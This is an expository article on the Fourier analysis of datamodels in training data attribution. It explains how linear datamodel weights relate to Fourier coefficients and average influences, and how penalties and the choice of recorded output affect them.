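# Fourier analysis of datamodels: a model's output as a function of which training examples are included

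## Training as a function of which examples are included

Training data attribution is the study of how the examples in a training set affect a machine-learning model's outputs. Researchers typically want to answer counterfactual questions, such as what a model would have output on a particular photograph if twenty specific images had been left out of its training set. They can always find out by retraining without those images, but this takes a full training run, and often several, because two runs on identical data seldom produce quite the same model. The result also applies only to that one deletion. A *datamodel* is a formula that predicts the outcome of such a retraining from just a list of the training examples used. Researchers fit it to the results of many retrainings on random subsets, then use it instead of training again.

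For training examples numbered 1 to N, the *inclusion vector* z = (z_1, …, z_N) has z_i = 1 when example i is in the subset and z_i = 0 when it is not, so each subset is one corner of an N-dimensional cube. The *output function* f(z) is one number read off a model trained on the subset z, such as its confidence in the correct answer for a test input, averaged over training randomness (initial weights, data order and so on). The architecture, training procedure, test input and choice of number stay fixed as z varies. The practitioner's question is then about two values of f, one at the corner where every coordinate is 1 and one at the corner with twenty zeros.

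The function f has too many inputs to tabulate. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so its cube has 2^50,000 corners, a number with about 15,000 digits. Any usable description of f has to come from a tiny sample of corners and assume that f is simpler than an arbitrary function on the cube.

### From retraining runs to a surrogate

*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term *datamodel* and the method. The method builds on surrogate modelling, in which engineers use a simple function to approximate a process too opaque to study directly. Here the process is choosing a subset of the training set, training a deep network on it, and evaluating that network on one input. Fitting the surrogate is a supervised learning problem, with subsets as the inputs and the recorded outputs as the labels. The surrogate's input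 shows which examples are present but not their contents, so each datamodel is specific to one training set, one learning algorithm and one test input. *MAGIC* (2025), a later paper on attribution, also defines the task as predicting the result of the evaluation directly from the choice of training data.

Ilyas and colleagues chose about the simplest possible surrogate, a constant plus one weight for each example present. To fit it, they trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, at 17 seconds each on one GPU, and another 2.85 million on subsets holding 10, 20 or 75 per cent of the images. The same networks serve every test input, since reading one more output from a trained network takes almost no compute. The surrogate's predictions correlated with the expected outputs at better than 0.99 on new subsets of the same kind. The method still takes too much compute for large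 models, and Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, observe that methods based on retraining have so far not scaled to them.

A sum of 50,000 fixed contributions describes the outcome of training a deep network surprisingly well. Why it does so, and what exactly the weights measure, were largely open questions until Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues addressed them in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022), a paper for the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations. They noticed that f is a real-valued function on the corners of a cube. Theoretical computer scientists have studied such functions for decades, mainly using Fourier analysis, though they have mostly focused on those whose only outputs are 0 and 1 (Boolean functions).

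The approach treats training as a black box. It uses no facts about architectures, gradients or loss surfaces, so its identities hold for any deterministic f, including one that comes from a badly trained network. Saunshi and colleagues make f deterministic by averaging over training runs, and suggest training about 10 to 50 times on each subset to estimate the average. Karchmer and colleagues, who use the same framework, fix the random seed instead, which gives a different deterministic function that depends on the seed chosen.

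The analysis also needs a rule for drawing subsets. Saunshi and colleagues include each example independently with probability p, the *sampling density*. They describe this as precisely the setting of linear datamodels, but that is not quite right, because Ilyas and colleagues drew subsets of one fixed size, a set fraction of the whole. The two methods barely differ for a large training set. With 50,000 images and p = 0.5, independent draws give subsets that average 25,000 images, with a standard deviation of about 112. Two given images appear together with probability 0.25, against 0.249995 when the size is fixed.

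Fixing the subset size, instead of including each example independently, changes the mathematics more than the numbers. It makes the inclusion variables dependent, so with 50,000 examples, any 49,999 of the variables determine the last. The set of all subsets of a fixed size is called a slice of the cube, and *Friedgut--Kalai--Naor theorem for slices of the Boolean cube* (2014) identifies the lack of a canonical Fourier basis as the most conspicuous difficulty on such domains. *Harmonicity and invariance on slices of the Boolean cube* (2015) starts from the question of how well a test, such as one that computes a low-degree polynomial, can distinguish the two ways of drawing subsets. Independent inclusion avoids the difficulty with the basis, and for datamodels on tens of thousands of examples it seems a fair idealisation of drawing a fixed fraction.

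### A basis matched to the sampling density

The *inner product* of two functions f and g on the cube is E[f·g], the average of their product over random subsets drawn at density p. It is the counterpart of the dot product for ordinary vectors. The squared length of f is E[f·f], and f and g are orthogonal, or at right angles, when E[f·g] = 0. Lengths and angles depend on p because more likely subsets count for more in the average. The aim is to write f as a weighted sum of simple functions that have length one and are orthogonal to one another.

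Start with a single example. Its inclusion variable z_i has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1−p)), which it is convenient to call s. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the standardised variable

φ_i = (z_i − p)/s.

*A Lower Bound for the Fourier Entropy of Boolean Functions* (Chang, 2025) gives φ_i the value √((1−p)/p) when example i is present and −√(p/(1−p)) when it is absent. These values are 1 and −1 at p = 0.5, 1/3 and −3 at p = 0.9, and 3 and −1/3 at p = 0.1, so the rarer event gets the value with the larger absolute value. For any p between 0 and 1, φ_i has mean 0 and mean square 1.

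For a set S of examples, let φ_S be the product of φ_i over all i in S, and let φ_∅ = 1 for the empty set. These products are orthonormal. In E[φ_S·φ_T], an example in both S and T contributes a factor φ_i², and an example in only one of them contributes a factor φ_i. Inclusions are independent, so the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations. If S and T differ, at least one example is in only one of them, and its factor E[φ_i] = 0 makes the whole product zero. If S = T, every factor is E[φ_i²] = 1, so the product is 1. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2021) proves the same for independent draws from any finite set of options, but inclusions are not independent in subsets of fixed size. There are 2^N products, and a function on the cube has 2^N values, so the products form a basis.

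Every output function therefore has exactly one expansion at density p:

f(z) = Σ_S f̂(S)·φ_S(z), with f̂(S) = E[f·φ_S].

The numbers f̂(S) are the *Fourier coefficients* of f, one for every set of examples, and the *degree* of a coefficient is the number of examples in its set. The only coefficient of degree zero is the mean of f. For CIFAR-10, there are 50,000 coefficients of degree one and about 1.25 billion of degree two. Each term of degree one depends on a single example. Terms of degree two and above are *interactions*, in which the effect of one example depends on the presence of others.

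O'Donnell also interprets the terms without referring to the basis. The degree-one term for example i, f̂({i})·φ_i, is the shift in the expected output when one learns whether example i is in the subset. The degree-two term for a pair is the shift from learning about both examples, minus the two separate shifts. Terms for larger sets follow the same inclusion-exclusion pattern. Statisticians call this the Hoeffding, Efron–Stein or ANOVA decomposition.

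Because the basis functions are orthonormal, squared length becomes a sum of squares, as in Pythagoras's theorem:

E[f²] = Σ_S f̂(S)².

Let B_k be the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of degree k. B_0 is the squared mean of f, and by *Parseval's identity*, B_1 + B_2 + … + B_N is the variance of f over random subsets. The variance in a model's output from the choice of training data therefore splits exactly into a part due to single examples, a part due to pairs, a part due to triples, and so on.

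The *degree-one share* is B_1 divided by the variance. In the theory, a *linear datamodel* is the best least-squares prediction of f by a constant plus one weight per included example (a regression on finitely many runs only estimates it). Any formula of that form is a combination of φ_∅ and the single-example functions φ_i. Because the basis is orthonormal, the best such combination keeps f's terms in those functions and drops the rest. The degree-one share is therefore the fraction of the variance that the linear datamodel explains, and the datamodel's squared error, the *residual*, is B_2 + B_3 + … + B_N.

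Other codings of the inclusion vector are common and change little. Saunshi and colleagues write +1 for presence and −1 for absence, but they then standardise, which gives the same φ_i and therefore the same coefficients. In O'Donnell's book, −1 means "true" and has probability p. Reading "true" as "present" reverses the sign of every odd-degree coefficient but does not change any B_k.

### Two examples, both needed or either sufficient

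Suppose the test input comes out right only when two particular training examples are both present, and the output is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Then f = z1·z2. Turning the definition of φ_i around gives z_i = p + s·φ_i, and O'Donnell's recipe for expanding a polynomial at density p is to plug this in:

z1·z2 = (p + s·φ1)(p + s·φ2) = p² + p·s·φ1 + p·s·φ2 + s²·φ1·φ2.

The four Fourier coefficients are p², p·s, p·s and s². All the others, for sets that contain any third example, are zero. Squaring gives B_0 = p⁴, B_1 = 2p²s² and B_2 = s⁴, and these add up to (p² + s²)², which is p² because s² = p − p². Parseval's identity holds, as it must: f equals 1 with probability p² and 0 otherwise, so E[f²] = p². The variance is p² − p⁴, and dividing B_1 = 2p³(1−p) by it leaves a degree-one share of

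2p/(1+p).

Now suppose instead that the two examples are interchangeable, perhaps because they are near-duplicates, and either one suffices. Then f = z1 + z2 − z1·z2, and the same substitution gives

f = (2p − p²) + (1−p)·s·φ1 + (1−p)·s·φ2 − s²·φ1·φ2.

Here B_1 = 2p(1−p)³, the variance is p(1−p)²(2−p), and the degree-one share is

2(1−p)/(2−p).

This is the earlier formula with 1−p in place of p, because the output in the second case fails exactly when both examples are absent, and each is absent with probability 1−p.

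| Density p | Both needed: constant, each single, pair | Degree-one share | Either suffices: constant, each single, pair | Degree-one share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01, 0.03, 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.19, 0.27, −0.09 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.81, 0.27, 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.99, 0.03, −0.09 | 0.18 |

The pattern arises because both functions depend only on how many of the two examples are in the subset. For z1·z2, the outputs at counts of zero, one and two are 0, 0 and 1, and no straight line fits all three. At p = 0.9, the subset holds both examples 81 per cent of the time, exactly one 18 per cent of the time and neither 1 per cent of the time. A line can fit the two common cases, (1, 0) and (2, 1), nearly perfectly, with a large error only on the remaining 1 per cent. At p = 0.1, the common counts are zero and one, where the output is 0 both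 times. A line fitted to those is almost flat, so it misses the rare case where both examples are present and the output is 1.

If two examples are interchangeable, the output is 0 when the subset contains neither and 1 when it contains one or both. At p = 0.9, nearly every subset contains at least one of them, so the output is nearly always 1, and the rare subsets that lack both account for all of the variance. This makes it hard to learn about redundancy from subsets that keep most of the data.

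Training is the same in every row of the table. The function f and the values of its full expansion don't change with density. Take z1·z2 with both examples present, where the output is 1. At p = 0.9 each φ_i equals 1/3, and the constant, the two single terms and the pair term contribute 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. At p = 0.1 each φ_i equals 3, and the contributions are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. The total is still 1, but the largest contribution now comes from the pair term instead of the constant. Density starts to matter when the expansion is cut off after degree one, as in a linear datamodel.

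A basis that makes truncation optimal has to depend on how the subsets are drawn. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, prove that every function of the inclusion vector is a unique polynomial in the raw variables in which no variable appears squared. The coefficients of this polynomial do not depend on p; for z1·z2, the only nonzero coefficient is 1. But the raw products are not orthogonal. The inner product of z1 with z1·z2 is p², so the squared coefficients do not add up to the variance, and keeping only the constant and linear terms does not give the best linear prediction. For z1·z2, this truncation predicts zero everywhere. For z1 + z2 − z1·z2, it gives z1 + z2, which predicts 2 when both examples are present and the true output is 1. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube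 via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, construct an explicit basis for any probability distribution on the cube. For the uniform distribution, this is the familiar p = 0.5 basis, made of products of +1s and −1s.

The highest degree at which f has a nonzero coefficient, however, is the same at every density p strictly between 0 and 1. O'Donnell defines the degree of a function as the smallest k for which the function is a sum of functions that each depend on at most k inputs, a definition that does not involve p. The pair coefficient of z1·z2 is s², which shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1 but is never zero between them. Changing the density can make an interaction hard to detect from a linear fit, as it does at p = 0.9, but does not remove the interaction.

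How much this should worry a practitioner depends on how quickly the function's behaviour changes with p. Saunshi and colleagues list as a limitation of their method that an arbitrary f could behave very differently at p = 0.5 and p = 0.6, but add that a trained network probably does not change much when its training set grows by a fifth. For the two small functions, this increase in p changes the degree-one share moderately, from 0.67 to 0.75 when both examples are needed and from 0.67 to 0.57 when either suffices. But the practitioner wants to know about the full training set with a few examples missing, where p is close to 1. As p approaches 1, the degree-one share approaches 1 when both examples are needed and 0 when either suffices.

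Both kinds of pair occur in practice. *ProxySPEX* (2025), which fits non-linear datamodels to networks trained on CIFAR-10, reports redundant interactions among highly similar training images and synergistic ones between images of different classes. Heidari and colleagues build both into a synthetic arithmetic task, where a query asks the model to compose three relations, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. Several groups of training data teach each relation. Groups that teach the same relation can substitute for one another, but the model needs at least one group for every relation in the query. With two relations and two groups for each, the idealised output is (z1 + z2 − z1·z2)(z3 + z4 − z3·z4), a function of degree four built from the two small ones.

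When one test input depends on both kinds of pair at once, the degree-one share need not rise or fall steadily with density. Let the output be z1·z2 plus z3 + z4 − z3·z4, on four different examples. The pairs share no coefficients except the constant, so their B_k add for every k ≥ 1. The degree-one share is 0.90 at p = 0.1, 0.67 at p = 0.5 and 0.90 at p = 0.9. At either end, the pair that a linear formula describes well has by far the larger variance, so it largely determines the combined share. A linear datamodel that explains 90 per cent of the variance at p = 0.9 can therefore miss most of the effect of removing both examples in the redundant pair, which would lower the output by one point.

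## What the coefficients of a linear datamodel measure

A linear datamodel has the form g(z) = θ_0 + θ_1·z_1 + … + θ_N·z_N, where θ_i is the change in the prediction when example i is added to the subset. Saunshi and colleagues prove that each of these weights is a rescaled Fourier coefficient and also the average effect of adding that example to a random subset. The proof uses only the orthonormal basis and Parseval's identity.

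### Minimising the squared error

The best linear datamodel minimises E[(f − g)²] over random subsets at density p. To compare g with f, write it in the same basis. Substituting z_i = p + s·φ_i gives

g = (θ_0 + p·Σ_i θ_i) + Σ_i s·θ_i·φ_i.

The degree-one coefficient of g for example i is therefore s·θ_i, and g has no coefficients of degree two or more. The Fourier coefficients of f − g are the coefficients of f minus those of g, so Parseval's identity turns the squared error into a sum of squares:

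E[(f − g)²] = (f̂(∅) − θ_0 − p·Σ_i θ_i)² + Σ_i (f̂({i}) − s·θ_i)² + B_2 + B_3 + … + B_N.

The weights have no influence on B_2 and the terms after it. All the other squares can reach zero at once. Setting

θ_i = f̂({i})/s = f̂({i})/√(p(1−p))

removes the square for example i, and the constant θ_0 = f̂(∅) − p·Σ_i θ_i then removes the first one. The error that remains is B_2 + B_3 + … + B_N, the residual. In the −1 and +1 coding of Saunshi and colleagues the weight appears as 2f̂({i})/σ, with σ = 2√(p(1−p)), which is the same number.

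Apart from the constant, which adjusts freely, the minimisation splits into N separate problems with one weight in each. Most regressions don't split this way, because adding a predictor changes the weights on others correlated with it. Here, the inclusion variables are independent, even for two near-duplicate photographs that may have almost the same effect on the network. With unlimited runs, regressing f on z_i alone would give the same θ_i as regressing it on all 50,000 inclusion variables.

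For the pair of examples that are both needed, f = z1·z2, each degree-one coefficient is p·s, so each weight is p. The constant is p² − 2p² = −p², and the linear datamodel is

−p² + p·z1 + p·z2.

At p = 0.5, the linear datamodel predicts −0.25 when the subset has neither example, 0.25 when it has one and 0.75 when it has both. The true outputs are 0, 0 and 1, so every prediction is off by 0.25 and the squared error is 0.0625, which equals B_2 = s⁴. At p = 0.9, the predictions are −0.81, 0.09 and 0.99. The large error occurs only on the rare subsets with neither example, so the average squared error is 0.0081, which again equals s⁴. The constant −p² makes the average prediction equal the average output over subsets. It should not be read as the output of a model trained on neither example, which is 0.

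When either example suffices, each degree-one coefficient is (1−p)·s. The weights are 1−p, the constant is p², and the residual is s⁴ as before.

### The weight as an average influence

The *average influence* of example i is the expected change in f when example i joins a subset whose other members are random draws at density p. Saunshi and colleagues show that this equals f̂({i})/s, the same expression as the weight. To see why, recall that φ_i is (1−p)/s when example i is present, which has probability p, and −p/s when it is absent, which has probability 1−p. Splitting the expectation E[f·φ_i] into these two cases gives

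f̂({i}) = p·((1−p)/s)·E[f | i present] − (1−p)·(p/s)·E[f | i absent].

Both multipliers equal p(1−p)/s, which is s. Dividing by s leaves

θ_i = E[f | i present] − E[f | i absent].

Each example is included independently, so the other examples have the same distribution in both averages. The difference between the averages is therefore the average change in f from adding example i, taken over random choices of the other examples. Ilyas and colleagues point out that this quantity is known in causal inference as the average treatment effect. Each trained network is a treated or an untreated case for every training example, so the random subsets amount to N randomised experiments that share their trials.

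A single case can be far from the average. When example i joins a particular subset, φ_i rises by exactly 1/s, and every Fourier term that contains i changes with it. The change in f is

θ_i + (1/s)·Σ f̂(S)·φ_{S without i},

where the sum runs over all sets S that contain i and at least one other example. These are the interactions of example i. Each product φ_{S without i} has mean zero over random subsets, so each interaction raises the effect of example i in some subsets and lowers it in others, and the two balance exactly. A linear datamodel keeps only θ_i, and so, as Heidari and colleagues note, its prediction changes by the same amount whichever other examples are present.

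Because the Fourier basis is orthonormal, the variance of example i's effect across random subsets is the sum of the squared coefficients of its interactions, divided by p(1−p). For z1·z2, adding example 1 changes the output by 1 if example 2 is present and by 0 otherwise. The mean effect is p, which is the weight, and the variance is p(1−p). The formula gives the same variance, s⁴/s² = p(1−p). If the output is instead 1 when either example is present, adding example 1 changes it only if example 2 is absent. This has probability 1−p, which is again the weight.

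The same reasoning applies if the model classifies a test point correctly exactly when the subset contains at least two of three particular images. Adding one of them changes the output only if exactly one of the other two is already in the subset, so each image's weight is 2p(1−p), or 0.5 at p = 0.5.

Game theorists had this result before anyone applied it to training data. In their version, the examples are players, a subset is a coalition, and f is the coalition's worth. A player's Banzhaf index is the change in worth when the player joins, averaged equally over all coalitions of the other players. In *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, Marichal and Mathonet (2010) credit Hammer and Holzman with showing that the best linear approximation at p = 0.5 has these indices as its weights. They credit Ding and colleagues with solving the approximation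 problem when players join independently, each with any probability. Marichal and Mathonet define the corresponding weighted index and prove that the best linear approximation is the only linear function with the same mean and indices as f.

Marichal and Mathonet also give a quick way to calculate the weight on z_i from the polynomial in the raw variables. The weight is the sum of the terms that contain z_i, with z_i removed and each remaining variable replaced by p. This gives p for z1·z2 and 1 − p for z1 + z2 − z1·z2. For the two-out-of-three function, z1·z2 + z1·z3 + z2·z3 − 2·z1·z2·z3, it gives 2p − 2p², as before.

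This procedure is partial differentiation. If each example has its own inclusion probability x_i, the expected output is the same polynomial with x_i in place of z_i, and θ_i is its slope in the direction x_i at the point where every probability equals p. The linear datamodel is the tangent plane at that point. Ilyas and colleagues use this to interpret the sampling density, since changing p moves the point of tangency. They note that averaging the influences uniformly over all densities from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, another standard measure of a player's contribution. For both of the two-example functions, this average is 0.5 per example.

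Ilyas and colleagues had already connected regression weights with influence in a narrower case. Their lemma covers random halves of the training set, an output that records only whether the model is correct, and ordinary least squares with inclusion coded as −1 and +1. As the number of trained models grows, each example's weight approaches half the difference in accuracy between models trained with and without that example, up to a factor of 1 + 2/N. The half appears because the codes for presence and absence are two units apart. The lemma has no ridge penalty, although Saunshi and colleagues describe it as a result for ridge regression.

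The lemma has a gap when every subset contains exactly half the examples. The −1s and +1s that encode each subset then add up to zero, so adding the same constant to every weight leaves every prediction unchanged, and least squares alone doesn't determine the weights. Including each example independently avoids this problem. Choosing the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights also resolves it, but the factor becomes N/(N−1) instead of 1 + 2/N. With 50,000 images, both factors are within 0.00005 of 1.

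Fixed-size subsets also slightly change what the difference in averages means. When image i is left out, another image must be included, so the difference measures the effect of having image i rather than a replacement. The N differences therefore sum to zero even if every example helps, whereas under independent inclusion they can all be positive.

### Ridge and lasso penalties

People usually fit a datamodel with a penalty on large weights rather than by plain least squares, because the number of weights is large compared with the number of training runs. The rest of the theorem describes the penalty's effect when the number of runs is unlimited, which separates its lasting effect on the weights from its help with noisy data.

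A ridge penalty adds λ·Σ_i θ_i² to the squared error, where λ ≥ 0 sets its strength. The constant θ_0 carries no penalty, so the problem still splits into one minimisation per example:

minimise (f̂({i}) − s·θ_i)² + λ·θ_i².

Setting the derivative to zero gives θ_i = s·f̂({i})/(s² + λ), which is the unpenalised weight divided by

1 + λ/(p(1−p)).

The penalty shrinks every weight by the same factor, so their ranking and ratios don't change. For z1·z2 at p = 0.5, λ = 0.0625 divides both weights by 1.25, reducing them from 0.5 to 0.4. The squared error rises from 0.0625 to 0.0675. At p = 0.9, the same λ would divide the weights by about 1.69, because the inclusion variables vary less and a weight of a given size reduces the error less but adds the same penalty.

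A lasso penalty adds λ·Σ_i |θ_i| instead. Writing θ_i* for the unpenalised weight, the problem for each example is to

minimise p(1−p)·(θ_i* − θ_i)² + λ·|θ_i|.

If the best θ_i is positive, setting the derivative to zero gives θ_i = θ_i* − λ/(2p(1−p)). If it is negative, the penalty moves it towards zero by the same amount. If |θ_i*| ≤ λ/(2p(1−p)), the best θ_i is zero, because any move away from zero increases the penalty by more than it reduces the error.

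Ilyas and colleagues used the lasso because they assumed that most training images have little effect on the model's output for any one test image. For CIFAR-10 test images, they tried values of λ up to 0.01 and chose one for each image by its error on held-out networks. With λ = 0.01 and p = 0.5, the lasso moves each weight towards zero by 0.02, stopping at zero, so unpenalised weights of 0.5, 0.03 and 0.015 become 0.48, 0.01 and 0. A ridge penalty with the same λ would give about 0.481, 0.029 and 0.014.

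A lasso weight is therefore an average influence shrunk toward zero by a fixed amount, so small influences shrink proportionally the most. This could matter when many similar images each contribute a little to a prediction. If 200 such images each had an average influence of 0.015, the lasso penalty would set all their weights to zero, although their influences add up to 3. The ridge penalty would keep about 96 per cent of that total. With a limited number of runs, the lasso can still predict better because it also removes thousands of weights that are mostly noise.

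### Deletion from the full training set

A weight measures an example's average effect over random subsets at one density, which can differ from the effect of deleting that example from the full training set. At p = 0.5, the two-example function that requires both examples and the one that requires at least one have the same weights, 0.5 for each example, and their linear datamodels differ only in the constant. But deleting one example from the full set lowers the first function's output by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged.

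Interaction terms account for the difference between an example's weight and its deletion effect. In the full training set at p = 0.5, every φ_j equals 1, so an example's interactions no longer average out. For z1·z2, the pair coefficient of 0.25 adds 0.25/s = 0.5 to the weight, giving a deletion effect of 1. For the interchangeable pair, the coefficient is −0.25, so the effect is 0. Weights fitted on larger subsets are closer to the deletion effect but harder to estimate.

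The same mismatch occurs with larger groups. Suppose a model classifies a test image correctly if its training subset contains at least 10 of 20 supporting images. Including one of these images changes the output only when exactly 9 of the other 19 are present. At p = 0.5, this has probability 0.176, so each of the 20 images has a weight of 0.176. Deleting any one of them from the full training set leaves 19, so the output stays the same.

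The reverse can also happen, with a weight of zero on an example that always matters. Let the output be 1 when exactly one of two examples is present and 0 when both or neither are. This function is called exclusive or, written z1 XOR z2, and as a polynomial it is z1 + z2 − 2·z1·z2. Its expansion is

2p(1−p) + (1−2p)·s·φ1 + (1−2p)·s·φ2 − 2s²·φ1·φ2.

At p = 0.5, both degree-one coefficients are zero and the pair coefficient is −0.5. The variance is 0.25, all of it from the degree-two term. The best linear datamodel has two zero weights and predicts 0.5 for every subset, so it is always off by 0.5. Yet adding example 1 always changes the output, raising it by 1 if example 2 is absent and lowering it by 1 if example 2 is present. These cases are equally common at p = 0.5, so the changes average to zero. They don't cancel at other densities. At p = 0.6, for example, both weights are −0.2.

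An exact zero of this kind requires an example that helps in some subsets and hurts in others. If adding example i never lowers the output, its influence in each subset is zero or more, so its average influence can be zero only if all of these influences are zero. A zero weight in an unpenalised datamodel would then mean that the example has no effect in any subset. This doesn't follow if the datamodel is fitted with the lasso, which also sets small positive influences to zero.

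Some evidence suggests that hidden effects of this sort are not widespread in image classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues took images with zero weight in their p = 0.5 datamodels, deleted random groups of 20 to 2,560 of them from the full CIFAR-10 training set, and retrained. The test outputs hardly changed. This is evidence against many zero-weight images having strong effects in the same direction, but it is a weak test for any one cancelling pair. If 40,000 images had zero weight, a random group of 2,560 would miss both members of a given pair about 88 per cent of the time.

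## Choosing what to record from each trained model

Training examples can interact quite differently in their effects on two outputs of the same trained network, so the choice of output partly determines how accurate a linear datamodel can be.

A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Let q be the probability of the correct class. The simplest output to record is correctness, which is 1 if the correct class has the highest score and 0 otherwise. Other candidates are q itself, the loss −log q, and the log-odds log(q/(1−q)). Another is the *margin*, the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, which equals the log of q divided by the largest wrong-class probability. With two classes, the margin and the log-odds are the same. With ten, the margin is larger by between 0 and log 9 (about 2.2). Correctness and q lie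 between 0 and 1 and the loss cannot go below 0, but the log-odds and the margin have no upper or lower limit.

### How a curved scale creates interactions

Suppose some quantity L is exactly additive, with L = c + a1·z1 + a2·z2, and the recorded output is h(L) for some function h. The coefficient on z1·z2 in the raw polynomial is then

h(c + a1 + a2) − h(c + a1) − h(c + a2) + h(c).

This is zero if h is a straight line. If h is curved, it is generally nonzero, and for small a1 and a2 it is roughly a1·a2 times the second derivative of h. The recorded output then has an interaction even though the two examples contribute to L independently.

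In this example, the log-odds are −2 + 4·z1 + 4·z2, which is exactly linear. The other outputs are computed from the log-odds, assuming two classes. The bottom row gives each output's degree-one share at p = 0.5.

| Examples present | Log-odds | Probability q | Loss | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0 |
| Either one | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 1 |
| Both | 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1 |
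| Degree-one share | 100% | 79% | 72% | 67% |

Adding either example first raises q by 0.762, and then adding the other raises it by only 0.117, though each adds 4 to the log-odds. The Fourier coefficients of q are 0.720 for the constant, 0.220 for each single example and −0.161 for the pair. These give B_1 = 0.096 and B_2 = 0.026, so B_1 is 79 per cent of their sum. The best linear datamodel for q is 0.280 + 0.439·z1 + 0.439·z2, which predicts a probability of 1.16 when both examples are present.

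In this table, correctness is the function z1 + z2 − z1·z2, the interchangeable pair. Whether two training examples count as redundant therefore depends on the scale of measurement as well as on the examples and the network. To predict q, one can still fit the log-odds and then convert the prediction to a probability, which here gives all four probabilities exactly with no extra weights.

However, the log-odds are not always linear. If the probabilities were 0.19, 0.59 and 0.99 with zero, one and two examples included, q would be exactly additive, but the log-odds would have a degree-one share of 93 per cent.

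How much the curvature matters also depends on where the random subsets fall along the curve. For example, 20 supporting images might each add 1 to log-odds that start at −10. At p = 0.5, most subsets contain around 10 of these images, which is where q rises steeply, and the degree-one share of q's variance is 92 per cent. At p = 0.9, q is above 0.99 in about 99 per cent of subsets, the rare exceptions account for most of its variance, and the degree-one share drops to 21 per cent. For the log-odds, the share is 100 per cent at both values of p. The loss also flattens when the model is confident and right, but when q is small the loss is close to minus the log-odds, so it stays nearly straight.

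The margin has a different flaw: it has a kink where the highest-scoring wrong class changes. Suppose the correct class has a fixed logit and two wrong classes have logits 2·z1 and 2·z2. Every logit is additive, but including either example lowers the margin by 2, and including both lowers it no further. At p = 0.5, the margin's degree-one share is 67 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for the log-odds, which combine the wrong classes smoothly.

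### The case for margins

Ilyas and colleagues give several reasons for recording the margin instead of whether the model was correct. Correctness discards information about the model's confidence, and least squares is not designed for outputs that are always 0 or 1. Also, for over 30 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images, either all the models they trained were right or all were wrong, so correctness did not vary and there was nothing to fit.

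To choose among the continuous outputs, they trained 200 networks on the same random subset and tested, for each test image, whether the 200 outputs looked normally distributed. They ran this test on correctness, q, the loss and the margin. For the margin, the p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for normal data, while for each of the other three, nearly every test rejected normality.

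This test compares the outputs on the same trained networks, but the subset never changes, so it compares only their seed noise. It cannot show whether the average output is a linear function of the subset. Ilyas and colleagues call the test a heuristic that is neither necessary nor sufficient for least squares to work. With unlimited runs, least squares finds the best linear datamodel whatever the shape of the noise. Normal noise mainly helps when runs are limited, because it makes a few extreme outputs less likely to distort the weights.

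There does not seem to be a comparison of degree-one shares for several outputs on the same networks. Such a comparison would be more conclusive, and it would need no extra training if the logits had been saved.

Saunshi and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the margin. They model the probability of the correct class as a sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−u)), with

u = α·(fraction of the supporting examples present − β).

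Here β is the fraction at which the probability reaches one half, and α sets how sharply it rises. The example above with 20 supporting images has α = 20 and β = 0.5. They use the log-odds of this probability as a stand-in for the margin, and their Corollary 4.3 shows that the average effect of deleting any set of examples on the log-odds is p times the sum of the examples' average influences. The factor p appears because an example that is already absent cannot be deleted. The one-line proof is that the log-odds function is the inverse of the sigmoid, so applying it returns u, which is linear in the inclusion variables and therefore has no Fourier coefficients of degree two or more.

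The corollary assumes that the probability is a sigmoid of an additive function, which makes the log-odds additive, but the argument does not show that a trained network's probabilities have this form. If the log-odds instead jumped from −3 to 3 at the tenth supporting image, they would have the same degree-one share as a hard threshold, because they would be a shifted and stretched copy of it. The result shows how linearity could arise, and why it might appear in margins when probabilities do not change linearly under group removal. Saunshi and colleagues presume that Ilyas and colleagues chose the margin because it gave better empirical results, but the published reasons are saturation and the shape of the noise, not a comparison of linear fits.

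*TRAK* (2023), which introduced an attribution method that replaces most of the retraining with gradients, records the log-odds. It notes that every method that predicts by adding up scores is limited if the output is not close to linear in the training examples. In one experiment, it fine-tuned the language model BERT on a question-answering task after removing a squashing function just before the final layer. The removal stopped the outputs from saturating and raised the attributions' score.

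That score is the *linear datamodeling score*, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs over random subsets. *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, computes it from 50 models trained on random halves of the data, and *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses 100, with the loss or the logits as the output. Rank correlation is insensitive to much of the curvature discussed here. In the two-example table, the linear datamodel for q ranks every subset correctly and would score 1, although it leaves 21 per cent of the variance unexplained.

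### Averages over test inputs and language-model outputs

Researchers often care about accuracy over a whole test set. The Fourier coefficients of an average are the averages of the coefficients, so averaging cannot create an interaction that no single test input has. But it can make interactions much harder to see, because the average can be nearly linear even when every input has strong interactions. Suppose there are 20 training examples and 190 test inputs, each of which needs a different pair of those examples. At p = 0.5, each input has a degree-one share of 67 per cent, but the average accuracy has a share of 97 per cent. Each training example belongs to 19 pairs, so its single effects accumulate, while each pair coefficient comes from one input and is divided by 190. If the pairs share no examples, the share stays at 67 per cent. Heidari and colleagues prove that when each input needs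 a particular set of training groups, the degree of the average accuracy is the size of the largest such set.

For language models, the usual approach treats predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) as a classification problem. *TRAK* adds up the log-odds of the correct tokens at the masked positions of a text. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) averages the per-token outputs over the whole sequence. For a text of fixed length, summing and averaging differ only by a constant factor, which does not affect the degree-one share. *MAGIC*'s example of an output is the loss on a test sample.

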